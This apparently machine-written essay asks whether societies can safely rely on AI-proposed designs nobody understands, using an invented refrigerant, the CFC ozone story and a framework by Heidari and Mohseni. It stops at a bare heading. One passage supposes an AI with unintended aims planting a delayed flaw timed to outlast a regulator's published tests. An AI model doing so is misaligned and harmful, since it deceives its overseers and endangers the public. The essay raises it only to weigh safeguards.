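# Relying on AI-proposed designs that people do not understand

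## What it means to rely on a design nobody understands

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems propose computer programs, mathematical proofs, drug molecules, machine parts and plans for people to use. When people proposed such things, they could usually explain how they worked. But an AI system can propose a molecule that does well in every trial even though nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can explain why. Whether a society can safely use such designs depends partly on facts, such as how many flaws the available checks catch, and partly on how much control people want to keep.

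A *design* is anything that someone might put to use, such as a program, device, molecule, industrial process or plan. *Relying* on a design means using it in a way that does harm if it fails. A hospital that uses an odd molecule as the refrigerant for its vaccine store relies on that molecule, while a chemist who only keeps it in a labelled vial does not.

### Proposing, checking and deciding

Someone has to propose a design, someone has to check it, and someone has to decide to use it. These jobs are easy to confuse because a single engineer may do all three in an afternoon, but AI can take over any one of them while people keep the others.

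In some drug research, AI only proposes the designs. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22 and 35 percent of its designs bound, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Two outside firms then made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. AI can also do the checking. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a trial in which Claude analyzed a contract laboratory's raw measurements, the kind chemists use to judge what a compound is and how pure it is. Each analysis took under 25 minutes, and Claude's purity figure was within a tenth of a percentage point of the laboratory's.

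People can hand over the decision without noticing. A manufacturer whose purchasing software orders whichever component scores best has handed that decision to the software, even if nobody in the firm would describe it that way.

Earlier tools automated particular steps in research and left people to judge the results. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that AI can perform the whole research cycle, including the checking and criticism that people would otherwise use to catch its errors.

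### Four terms and a smoke alarm

A smoke alarm on a bedroom ceiling is enough to separate four ideas that often travel together.

A *specification* is a written statement of what a design must and must not do. The specification for the smoke alarm might require it to wake a sleeper when smoke reaches a certain density, stay silent when someone makes toast, and last ten years. A landlord can have this document without having an alarm that meets it.

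*Verification* means establishing that a design meets a stated requirement. A tenant who holds a smouldering match under a smoke alarm and hears it go off has verified that it responds to smoke, but may have no idea what is inside it.

*Understanding* a design means being able to explain why it works, predict when it will fail and contest claims about it. An engineer who has never visited the flat can explain that in a common type of smoke alarm, smoke scatters a beam of light onto a sensor. The engineer can also predict that dust will cause false alarms, and can dispute claims on the packaging. But the engineer can't tell from this whether the alarm in the flat works, because its battery may be dead.

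An *audit* is an examination of a design, or of the people responsible for it, by someone independent of its makers. A fire inspector who reads a landlord's maintenance log for the smoke alarms and asks who changed the batteries is carrying out an audit. The inspector can do this without testing the alarms or knowing any optics, even if the town has no written standard for alarms.

Verification is slightly less independent than the rest, because it needs at least one stated requirement. The tenant required the alarm to make a noise when there is smoke, and the match test settled whether it did. The test did not show whether toast would set the alarm off or whether it would still work in its tenth year.

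Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding as something a community holds, spread across its members and passed on to new ones. In this sense a smoke alarm is understood even though hardly any tenant understands it, because somebody does, and a tenant with a complaint can find that person and ask questions. With a design nobody understands, there is no such person to ask. Heidari and Mohseni's distinction between verified and understood findings also fits AI output well. A *verified finding* is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the community accepts. It becomes an *understood finding* when people can also explain, defend and contest it.

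### An invented refrigerant

Suppose a maker of air conditioners asks an AI system for a better refrigerant, the fluid that absorbs heat indoors as it evaporates and releases it outdoors as it condenses. The system returns a recipe for a blend of four compounds, and chemists can make it. In the laboratory, the blend cools more per unit of electricity than any known refrigerant, does not burn, and passes the standard toxicity tests.

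Nobody can fully explain the blend's chemistry. Accepted models predict that it should perform only moderately well and that the least abundant of its four compounds should contribute nothing. Yet when the chemists leave that compound out, most of the blend's advantage disappears. So they also can't say with any confidence what the blend will turn into after fifteen years beside warm copper and compressor oil.

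A buyer of a refrigerant needs to know fairly little about it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises firms considering an alternative refrigerant to find out whether it is legal for the intended use, what restrictions apply, how well it will work, and whether it could cause problems for customers or liability for the firm. A buyer can get all of this from a supplier and a public list.

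The regulator has to know what the fluid does to people and surroundings. The EPA's Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP) programme judges substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It reviews each substitute's potential for ozone depletion and global warming, toxicity, flammability, and effects on worker and consumer safety, local air quality and ecosystems. The evidence on flammability includes tests of consumer appliances by independent laboratories. Under the principles in EPA's *Overview of SNAP*, a substitute need not be free of risk, and the agency restricts only those that are significantly worse than the alternatives. The invented refrigerant could plausibly pass, since its maker can supply measurements for these items without knowing why the fluid cools so well, but the list covers only kinds of harm that people already knew to look for.

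Society also has concerns that go beyond the buyer's and that the regulator's tests can't settle, even when the results are good. These include how many homes, hospitals and food stores will depend on the fluid in ten years, whether anyone would notice if it did slow harm and trace the harm back to it, whether a replacement would be available, and who could order the change.

### How a design goes wrong

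The AI system may have made an honest mistake. For example, it might have predicted that the blend would stay stable for twenty years, when in fact the blend starts to decompose in the sixth year and eats through the seals. Longer and harsher testing has a fair chance of exposing this kind of mistake. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it as an advantage for automated science that "nature is honest", meaning that experiments may be noisy and hard to interpret but are not deliberately misleading. King also warns that such systems could "automate error". A system that many laboratories share could repeat the same mistake in all of them.

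A design can also meet its specification and still cause harm because the specification left something out. In the 1920s and 1930s, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which were toxic, flammable or both. CFCs were stable, did not burn, had low toxicity and cooled efficiently, as their makers wanted. But they were so stable that they lasted long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine that destroyed ozone. The requirements did not mention the ozone layer because nobody knew CFCs could damage it, so testing them more thoroughly against those requirements would not have revealed the problem.

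The CFC case suggests that understanding a design is not enough. Chemists understood the molecule rather well, but they did not know what it would do in the upper atmosphere. Finding the fault took people who understood the chemistry there.

Finally, the flaw may be deliberate. A person who tampered with the AI system could have planted it, or the system itself could have, if training had left it with aims that its makers did not intend. In the refrigerant, the scarce fourth compound might stay harmless for eight years and then begin to break down into a poison, timed to outlast every test in the regulator's published methods. Random sampling may catch an accidental flaw, but King's remark about honest nature is no reassurance here, because whoever plants a flaw can read the test protocol first and design the flaw to pass.

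Accidental or planted, a defect that the checks in use do not reveal is a *hidden flaw*.

### When failure becomes catastrophic

Most bad designs do limited damage, so people can learn from their failures. A kettle with a faulty switch fails in the first month, in a few kitchens, and the maker recalls it. This way of learning stops working when the harm comes late, spreads widely or cannot be undone.

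Delay matters because adoption continues in the meantime. If manufacturers fill ten million air conditioners a year with the new refrigerant and the seals begin to fail in the sixth year, about sixty million units contain the fluid before anyone has a reason to worry. If investigators need two more years to identify the cause, the number rises to eighty million, and nobody can recover the gas that has leaked into the atmosphere. Wide adoption also makes the investigation harder, because few unaffected buildings remain for comparison, and it leaves few factories making the old refrigerant.

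CFCs entered commercial use in the 1930s. Concern about their effect on ozone arose in the 1970s, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol. After the phase-out had begun, the European Environment Agency judged that the ozone layer was unlikely to recover fully before 2050. It also found that halons, a related group of chemicals, were still building up in the air, contrary to earlier expectations.

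For a planted flaw the delay need not be bad luck, since whoever plants it can choose a slow one.

Some unexplained designs call for more caution than others. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use verified findings that nobody understands, so long as papers label them as such. They would have researchers first explain findings whose failure would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue. A refrigerant meant for every building in a country should therefore be among the first designs explained, while an improvement to a board-game program can probably remain unexplained.

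### How far AI design had come by late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were writing software, producing machine-checked proofs that no person had yet understood, and proposing working proteins. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) observes that the human scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. But King notes that most systems still automate a single task, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the recent discoveries came in areas where verification is relatively fast, which excludes a refrigerant that needs fifteen years of ageing.

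In one case from biology, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team gave Claude one brief, which was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude agents then worked for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

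The agents made the discovery during a detour, according to Constantin. One of them was looking through the raw DNA next to an odd enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature for earlier work before filing its report. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial repeats that became the basis of gene editing. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software misses this kind of discovery because it sorts sequences by features that someone chose in advance.

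Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the virus transcribes the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on those RNAs. Constantin reports that when the company announced the find, it could not say what the system is for.

How much Claude itself proposed is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports an objection from a University of Copenhagen expert, who said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists provided "only high-level direction".

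The enzyme system is partly verified, but nobody understands it. It is a product of nature and not yet a design, though that could change. Anthropic notes in its announcement that CRISPR itself began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Anyone who built a medical tool on the new enzyme today would be relying on something whose purpose no one knows. So far, people have kept control over whether to build one.

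### Four views and what divides them

Some people think a society should understand a technology before relying on it, especially where failure would be serious. Others would accept the refrigerant if it passed good enough tests, even if nobody could explain how it works. A third group prefers formal proof, in which a small program called a proof checker confirms every step of an argument that the design meets its specification. A fourth group thinks other AI systems should do the checking because people cannot keep up.

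Much of the disagreement is about whether checking a design is easier than producing it, as all the alternatives to understanding seem to require, and whether people keep checking once a machine is usually right. It is also unclear how closely an AI system's analysis of risks matches human experts' conclusions. Even a perfect match might not be enough if part of the value of a decision about risk lies in people having reached it themselves.

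## The case for understanding a technology before relying on it

Many arguments for keeping people involved in research depend on the faults of AI systems. They make things up and repeat their own errors, so somebody has to check their work. These arguments get weaker as models improve. Heidari and Mohseni instead assume that AI is better than human researchers at the main work of science, with fewer mistakes, less bias and more output, and ask whether people would still have a reason to understand what the AI finds.

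They imagine an oracle that correctly answers any question, whether about a vaccine for a new virus or an old mathematical conjecture, but never gives a reason. They write that people would use its answers, and should. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. They assume only that the oracle is competent, and intend the argument to hold whether or not it shares human aims.

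### What people would lose

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it. *Capability retention* is a community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

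The invented refrigerant shows how people can have one of these abilities without the others. The chemists comprehend part of it, since they know which four compounds it contains and how they measured its cooling. They can't easily assess a claim that it will last fifteen years, because they have no theory they could use to argue that it won't. Capability retention matters when they need to develop the next refrigerant. If manufacturers let their refrigerant chemists go because the AI designs better fluids, nobody will be able to replace the blend once the AI company withdraws the model, even if a complete explanation of the blend is archived. Heidari and Mohseni expect that people will often still comprehend AI results. They worry more about the other two abilities, and they cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well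 and were worse at debugging, without having saved much time.

They give three independent reasons to care about understanding. The *intrinsic* reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. This will probably persuade few people who do not already feel that way, and on its own it would hardly justify keeping a good refrigerant out of a hospital.

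The *instrumental* reason is that understanding lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems themselves. An AI with an excellent record may still go wrong in a new domain or pursue goals that people do not share. To detect this, people need a check that does not depend entirely on the AI, and for now such a check requires people who understand the subject.

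The third reason is *collective self-determination*. A society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and Heidari and Mohseni argue that people can neither contest nor correct what they do not understand. That seems too strong, since residents who get headaches whenever the air conditioning runs can vote to remove the refrigerant without knowing any chemistry. But they can only do so after the headaches start, and the manufacturer can reply that something else is the cause. Understanding the refrigerant would let them object earlier and on better grounds.

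Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that the instrumental reason would lose much of its weight if someone solved the problem of giving AI the right aims and could prove it. They add that the other two reasons would weigh as much as before. So as people get better at checking AI systems from the outside, this case should weaken for readers who care only about safety, but not for those who care about self-government.

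### A test for handing work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from these reasons. *Human understanding* means that researchers hand a task to AI only if their community can still understand, defend and dispute the results without the AI's help, and will keep the skills to do so. *Human direction* means that accountable people continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. The people affected by research, and the institutions that represent them, decide its goals and uses. Researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups share some decisions, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

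A refrigerant project contains several tasks, and the test gives different answers for them:

- **Choosing the goal.** Someone has to decide whether to look for the most efficient fluid or, say, the one that is easiest to recover from an old machine. That falls under human direction, so the manufacturer, the regulator and the people who will live with the machines should settle it.
- **Generating candidates.** An AI may propose thousands of blends. A named chemist then answers for the ones the laboratory pursues, gives reasons, and has real authority to refuse the AI's favourite. Heidari and Mohseni ask for a name because no outsider can observe whether a chemist really "chose" the blend that the AI had ranked first.
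- **Repeating the measurements.** AI can do most of this, since confirming a result adds no new understanding. They allow it on the condition that researchers already understand the work under examination.
- **Saying what the results mean.** Researchers keep the final judgment. If the AI explains the role of the fourth compound and the chemists merely accept the explanation, they hold testimony, much as a patient does who repeats what the doctor said.

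The hypothetical project does not meet the criterion of human understanding. The AI picked the fourth compound, no chemist can reconstruct why it helps, and nobody could defend the claim of long-term stability without going back to the AI. The project might still meet the criterion of human direction if identifiable people chose the goal and approved the product.

The refrigerant can stay on the market even if it fails the test. Heidari and Mohseni intend the test to determine what scientists may record as understood, and they leave society free to use technologies that fail it.

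### Using a design before anyone understands it

Heidari and Mohseni put a lot of weight on understanding, but their view still allows people to use a treatment before anyone can explain it. They point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still prescribe lithium without one. A treatment that succeeds in clinical trials can go to patients while researchers look for the explanation. It is recorded as a verified finding, and becomes an understood one if they find it. Heidari and Mohseni also note that verification doesn't quite establish truth. Replication shows that a result is robust, and a formal proof shows that a formal statement follows, provided the formalization is right and the checker is sound.

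They propose four rules for the period in between. Under the *labelling* rule, a paper that reports the blend must state whether any human can explain why it performs as it does. The *dependence* rule applies to everyone who builds on that paper. An engineer who designs a hospital cooling plant assuming the blend is stable has to say that nobody understands why it should be. Otherwise, later papers could keep citing the same figure until it looked like settled chemistry. Under the rule on *building understanding*, explaining a verified finding counts as research in its own right, which funders pay for and universities credit. Under the *priority* rule, researchers try to explain the most important findings first, so a refrigerant for every building comes before a program that plays board games.

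The priority rule will matter most if AI produces results much faster than people can understand them. Suppose a field has 1,000 verified findings and its members can explain 900. Each year, AI systems add 1,000 verified findings and people explain 100 more. After five years the field has 6,000 verified findings and can explain 1,400 of them, or about 23 percent, down from 90 percent. No labelling scheme will close that gap, so the field can only choose which 1,400 to understand. Heidari and Mohseni would let each field decide how large a gap to accept.

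None of this needs an exception to their framework. They reserve the exception, an *urgent-need track*, for cases where speed matters so much that researchers should skip the work of understanding during the research itself. Suppose doctors discovered that the fluid in most vaccine refrigerators was turning poisonous, and needed a substitute within weeks. A government might then let AI run the whole investigation and interpret the results. Heidari and Mohseni attach four conditions:

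1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
3. Those who suspend the requirement disclose it.
4. The results get priority for later explanation.

Human direction still applies throughout. Democratic processes are slow, though, and the track is for emergencies, so in practice a government would probably have to agree on the procedure beforehand. Heidari and Mohseni defend the track by arguing that people will set understanding aside for speed with or without rules, and that the track at least brings such decisions into the open.

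The four rules have two gaps as a guide to relying on designs. They apply to researchers who publish papers, and a manufacturer does not have to publish. Heidari and Mohseni concede that companies are not bound by scientific norms in the same way, and that following their recommendations would help but not be enough. The rules also set no deadline for explaining a design. If nobody ever explains the fourth compound, the blend can stay in every building for thirty years with an accurate label. A regulator who took the view seriously would want to add a rule, such as a cap on sales that rises as the explanation improves.

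### The strict version

A stricter version of the view would forbid anyone to rely on a design until somebody can explain it. Hardly anyone seems to defend this for all technologies. One reason is that lithium helps people with bipolar disorder even though nobody fully understands how it works. Another is that people would have to go without a design's benefits while they waited for an explanation.

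The political theorist Langdon Winner came close in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), suggesting as a general maxim that technologies should have a scale and structure that nonexperts can grasp at once. That goes further than requiring one expert who can explain the design, and it would rule out most refrigerators as well as the invented refrigerant. Winner also proposed ranking technologies by the dependency they create. Winner's reason, which resembles Heidari and Mohseni's third, is that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change them. But Winner granted that the proposals had "overtones of utopianism and unreality" and that nobody knew how to build such a technology starting from society as it was.

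Winner put more trust in a method the book calls epistemological Luddism. A group agrees in advance to disconnect a technology for a while, without destroying it, and studies what happens to the group's habits and needs. This would be a fairly good way to test whether people who rely on AI designs can still do the work themselves. A firm could switch off its design system for three months and see whether its chemists can still produce a usable refrigerant.

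In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions (quoted in *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault). Some witnesses had objected that this would hold AI back in critical domains, but the committee wanted AI to remain intelligible "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The rule covers decisions that an AI system makes about people. It does not obviously cover a refrigerant that an AI system designed, because the refrigerant makes no decisions, although it could affect many lives.

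Most recent writers who put understanding first take a milder position. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) use "first" to mean that engineers must plan for human understanding from the outset, though the understanding itself may develop during or after use. They want engineers to write down who should understand what, and for which purpose. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things. Like Heidari and Mohseni, they think understanding remains valuable when people no longer need it to catch errors. They have tried the approach only on hypothetical cases, including one in which an AI discovers an energy technology, so nobody yet knows whether it works in a real engineering firm.

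### What chlorofluorocarbons show

Only the instrumental reason can be tested against history. If it is right, communities that understand a technology should be better at foreseeing, diagnosing and repairing the harm it does. CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, are a natural test case.

In 1930, the American engineer Thomas Midgley presented the first chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant to the American Chemical Society. He inhaled some and blew out a candle with it, correctly showing that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

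Over the next four decades, people who understood CFCs well as products saw no danger in them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one CFC in the air over the Atlantic and found it everywhere. The amounts suggested that most of what industry had ever released was still in the air. Lovelock thought the gas would make a useful tracer for air movements and saw no hazard in it.

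Two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, asked where the gas would eventually go. It hardly dissolves in rain and reacts with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, and the sunlight that reaches the ground does not break it apart. So it would drift upward for decades until it met ultraviolet light strong enough to knock off a chlorine atom. They then worked out what the chlorine would do:

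Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). In the second, a loose oxygen atom frees the chlorine. Together, the reactions turn ozone and a loose oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published the argument in 1974, when nobody had measured this ozone loss.

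In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s, much more than the theory had predicted. Researchers needed a few more years to discover that the theory had left out a set of reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the polar winter.

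This supports the instrumental reason. Reasoning from chemistry revealed a harm from CFCs that product tests could not, eleven years before the ozone hole did. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 based on this theory. Scientists already had a likely explanation for the hole when it appeared.

But chemists in 1930 already understood the CFC molecule, so the strict version of the view would have allowed CFCs, and a paper that followed the labelling rule would have labelled them as understood. The relevant atmospheric science barely existed. That same year, Sydney Chapman published the first chemical account of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone. Scientists also failed to predict the size of the ozone hole from what they understood. Researchers found it through ozone readings taken at Halley Bay since the 1950s, which began long before anyone suspected refrigerants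 of damaging ozone.

The case also narrows what people need to understand about the invented refrigerant. Once the blend leaks, its four compounds disperse, and each one's effect on the atmosphere depends on its own structure, which the chemists know. They could repeat Molina and Rowland's reasoning without knowing why the blend cools so well. But their ignorance does keep them from predicting how the mixture will age inside the machine. A regulator would therefore do better to list the ways the fluid might do harm and ask, for each, whether anyone can predict what will happen, than to ask only whether anyone understands the fluid.

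The CFC case alone cannot show how often understanding a technology helps people limit its harms. People remember CFCs partly because someone traced the harm to its source, and harms that were never traced can't be counted.

### Whether understanding is always being lost

A sceptic can answer that scientists lose understanding all the time and science still works. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Perhaps people who want to preserve understanding are only attached to the way their own generation worked.

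Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding has always been a matter of degree, and that it matters more whether the community as a whole is gaining or losing it. When physicists stopped building their own instruments, the understanding usually passed to toolmakers and specialists, whom physicists could consult. But AI can take over a task without any human acquiring the understanding behind it.

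Heidari and Mohseni compare this with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether they had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand both it and the program. A proof that an AI system finds by itself may have no strategy that a person can recognize.

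The reply works when no human understands the design, but it is much weaker if the AI system can teach people. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can gain genuine understanding with AI help, so an AI that explained the fourth compound to a class of graduate students might leave the field better off. Whether people would sit through the lessons once the product worked is an empirical question, and the programming experiment they cite offers a little evidence that people would not.

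### Whether an AI could do the understanding

The other objection is that although a community must understand its technology, not every member of the community has to be human. If an AI system can explain and criticize scientific claims, perhaps scientists should count it as a colleague. The community would then understand the refrigerant, because the system that designed it does.

Heidari and Mohseni leave open whether AI systems could be members, noting that communities confer membership and have changed their minds about it before. Their main reply is that membership would not help, because understanding serves human ends only when people hold it. It lets them explain, predict and contest claims about the world they act on. If an AI system's understanding cannot pass to people, a society that relies on it is in the same position as one that relies on an oracle.

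They add that current AI systems are not bound by professional norms and have no reputation at stake when they make claims. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, asks why scientists trust one another's explanations when nobody can inspect a colleague's brain. Mo answers that scientists who give unreliable explanations lose credibility, their community can expel those who cheat, and colleagues can ask them follow-up questions. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers may not reflect how it reached its result.

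Mo wants to replace those social pressures with automatic records of everything an agent does. Under this proposal, nobody needs to know how an AI system came up with an idea, so long as people can follow the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence. For the refrigerant, such records would show which experiments the AI ran and which results it threw away, which would help expose a selective report. But the chemists would still not know why the fourth compound matters.

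How well the main reply works depends on why people want understanding. If they want it in order to govern themselves, an AI colleague is no substitute, just as an adviser who understands the budget can't replace a parliament that does. Heidari and Mohseni make a similar argument against letting AI choose research questions, even if it knows people's values. If people want understanding in order to avoid disasters, the reply is stronger. An AI system that understood how the blend decays, and warned its owners a year before the seals failed, would provide much of the protection they want from understanding. The owners would still need some reason to believe the warning, and to believe that the seals were sound before the system gave it.

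### Control, and the feeling of understanding

James Evans and Eamon Duede observed in *After Science* (*Science*, 2025) that AI lets people control nature faster than they come to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni build on that observation to argue that control without understanding falls short of self-determination.

Some philosophers would hesitate to call it control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts to science the idea of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018. On this account, putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may be unable to influence the system or understand it. Control, which comes in degrees, also requires a connection between how the system reaches its decisions and what the relevant people understand, by the standards of their own discipline.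 The disagreement with Evans and Duede may be mostly about the word "control", since a firm that fills ten million air conditioners with the blend controls the temperature of ten million rooms very well but has little ability to correct the blend when something goes wrong.

People can also be mistaken about whether they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three such mistakes. In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, scientists think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. A chemist whose model predicts the blend's pressure almost perfectly might take this for an explanation, but even a very accurate model may have little to do with the process that produces the data. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when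 they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Refrigerant researchers, for example, might stop thinking about ways to cool a building without refrigerant. In the *illusion of objectivity*, scientists believe the AI has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it reflects those of its training data and developers.

The evidence cited for the first illusion comes largely from studies of the general public and students. People who learned that scientists understood some phenomenon well reported, without basis, that they understood it better themselves. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. Chemists could plausibly make the same mistake about a molecule, but these studies did not test that.

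The other two illusions would arise in a future that Messeri and Crockett predicted, in which science becomes a monoculture, as efficient as a field planted with a single crop and as vulnerable to one disease. Heidari and Mohseni cite later research that links AI use to a narrower range of topics across science, which fits the prediction. They caution that better systems may be able to compensate, for instance by deliberately varying their methods. Messeri and Crockett doubt that better models can solve the problem, because it comes from how much people trust the tools, and people trust a tool more when it is more convincing. They do not want scientists to give up AI. They think the risk is low when researchers use it for work they could do themselves, and they recommend teams whose members differ in background and training.

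The labelling rule relies on researchers to report whether anyone can explain a result, but a researcher under an illusion of explanatory depth will honestly report that someone can. As a safeguard, Heidari and Mohseni propose having other people check whether researchers can explain their work without the AI. This could happen in qualifying examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where researchers already have to answer for their work. Proposals for comprehension audits extend the idea to the people who approve a design. An examiner could ask the refrigerant's chemists what would happen if the fourth compound were slightly impure, then run the experiment to see whether they were right.

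## The case for relying on designs that pass tests

A chemist who fails such an examination may still have years of good measurements. People who would accept the refrigerant because of its test results think a buyer needs those measurements, and that an explanation would be welcome but add little.

### Reliability without trust

Scientists constantly use results they can't check themselves. Many philosophers think this requires trust, which is possible only between people who can be held accountable for their mistakes. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) argued that AI leaves scientists with no one to trust in this way. A deep neural network, which learns its internal rules from data, can't be held accountable, and no person can be trusted in its place because nobody understands everything it learned in training.

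Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that a scientist can rely on such a network without trusting it, provided that trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context at hand. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the folded shapes of proteins. Nobody can follow how it reaches a prediction, but there is a good way to score its predictions. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023) describes a blind contest, held every two years since 1994, in which research groups predict protein structures and their answers are compared with experimental results. AlphaFold2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin. A biologist can therefore trust the people who run the contest and merely rely on the network. Durán (2025) defends a similar position, computational reliabilism, which holds that an output is justified if a reliable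 algorithm produced it.

The contest measures how accurate a system is on average, though, not whether a particular prediction is right. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value for further modelling, and that experiments come much later. A good average is enough for that, because a wrong structure usually wastes only some laboratory time. A firm about to fill ten million air conditioners needs to know whether the particular blend it is using is good. If 95 of the AI system's last 100 refrigerants had turned out well, there might still be a one-in-twenty chance that this one is bad. The chance could easily be higher, since a blend that contradicts accepted models may have little in common with the other hundred. So the firm has to test the blend as well as the system that proposed it.

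Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann. They agree that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they think science also aims at understanding. They accept relying on a human expert because the expert still understands the work and others can question that person. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community lacks that understanding, and reliability doesn't make up for it.

Ortmann could accept this whole reply and still buy the refrigerant, since the reply concerns what science is for. It matters more when the refrigerant fails, because the owners will want to know what to change and can't learn that from a list of past successes.

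### Anaesthesia, lithium and the cost of waiting

Surgeons in Boston publicly demonstrated ether in 1846, and general anaesthesia spread within months. Researchers have since identified many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but still cannot fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed manic patients, and doctors still prescribe it for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. If surgeons had waited for a theory, generations of patients would have been awake during operations or not had them at all.

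These drugs also did harm that the first trials had not revealed. Chloroform came into use as an anaesthetic in November 1847. Less than three months later Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died under it while a doctor removed her toenail. Chloroform killed perhaps one patient in a few thousand, and doctors argued for decades about how it did so. In the meantime, they made anaesthesia safer by recording deaths, watching patients' breathing and pulse, and changing drugs. An effective dose of lithium is close to a toxic one, so doctors measure its level in the blood. They also learned from long use that lithium can damage the kidneys and thyroid, and they now test for that damage.

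So the example of medicine supports relying on tests, provided that people keep testing a treatment after it is in use. This reliance is safer in medicine because a doctor can stop giving lithium to a patient who reacts badly, whereas nobody can withdraw a refrigerant that has leaked into a town's air.

Suppose an AI-designed drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and researchers would need five years to explain how it works. Waiting for the explanation would allow 50,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. Suppose also that a hidden flaw, if the drug has one, would kill 200,000 people before doctors noticed, and that the explanation would reveal it in time. Then waiting would save lives on average only if the chance of such a flaw were above one in four, which would be a very pessimistic estimate for a drug that had done well in trials.

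The harm from delay is a strong argument for using a cure without waiting, but a fairly weak one for a modest improvement like the refrigerant, because existing refrigerants already work. If the new one's better efficiency saved 100 lives a year, a five-year wait would lose 500 lives. With the same 200,000 deaths at stake, waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of a flaw were above one in 400.

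Heidari and Mohseni, who accept that doctors may use a treatment nobody can explain, reply that losing understanding is also a harm. They argue that, in the extreme, humanity's survival depends on people being able to rebuild, revise or replace the systems they rely on. They concede that these replies don't remove the downside of delay, since money spent explaining something that works can't be spent finding something new.

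The argument about survival is hard to apply to a decision about a single drug. No single drug makes humanity dependent, and a regulator who approves a thousand designs one at a time may never have a reason to consider the argument.

### Building for failure

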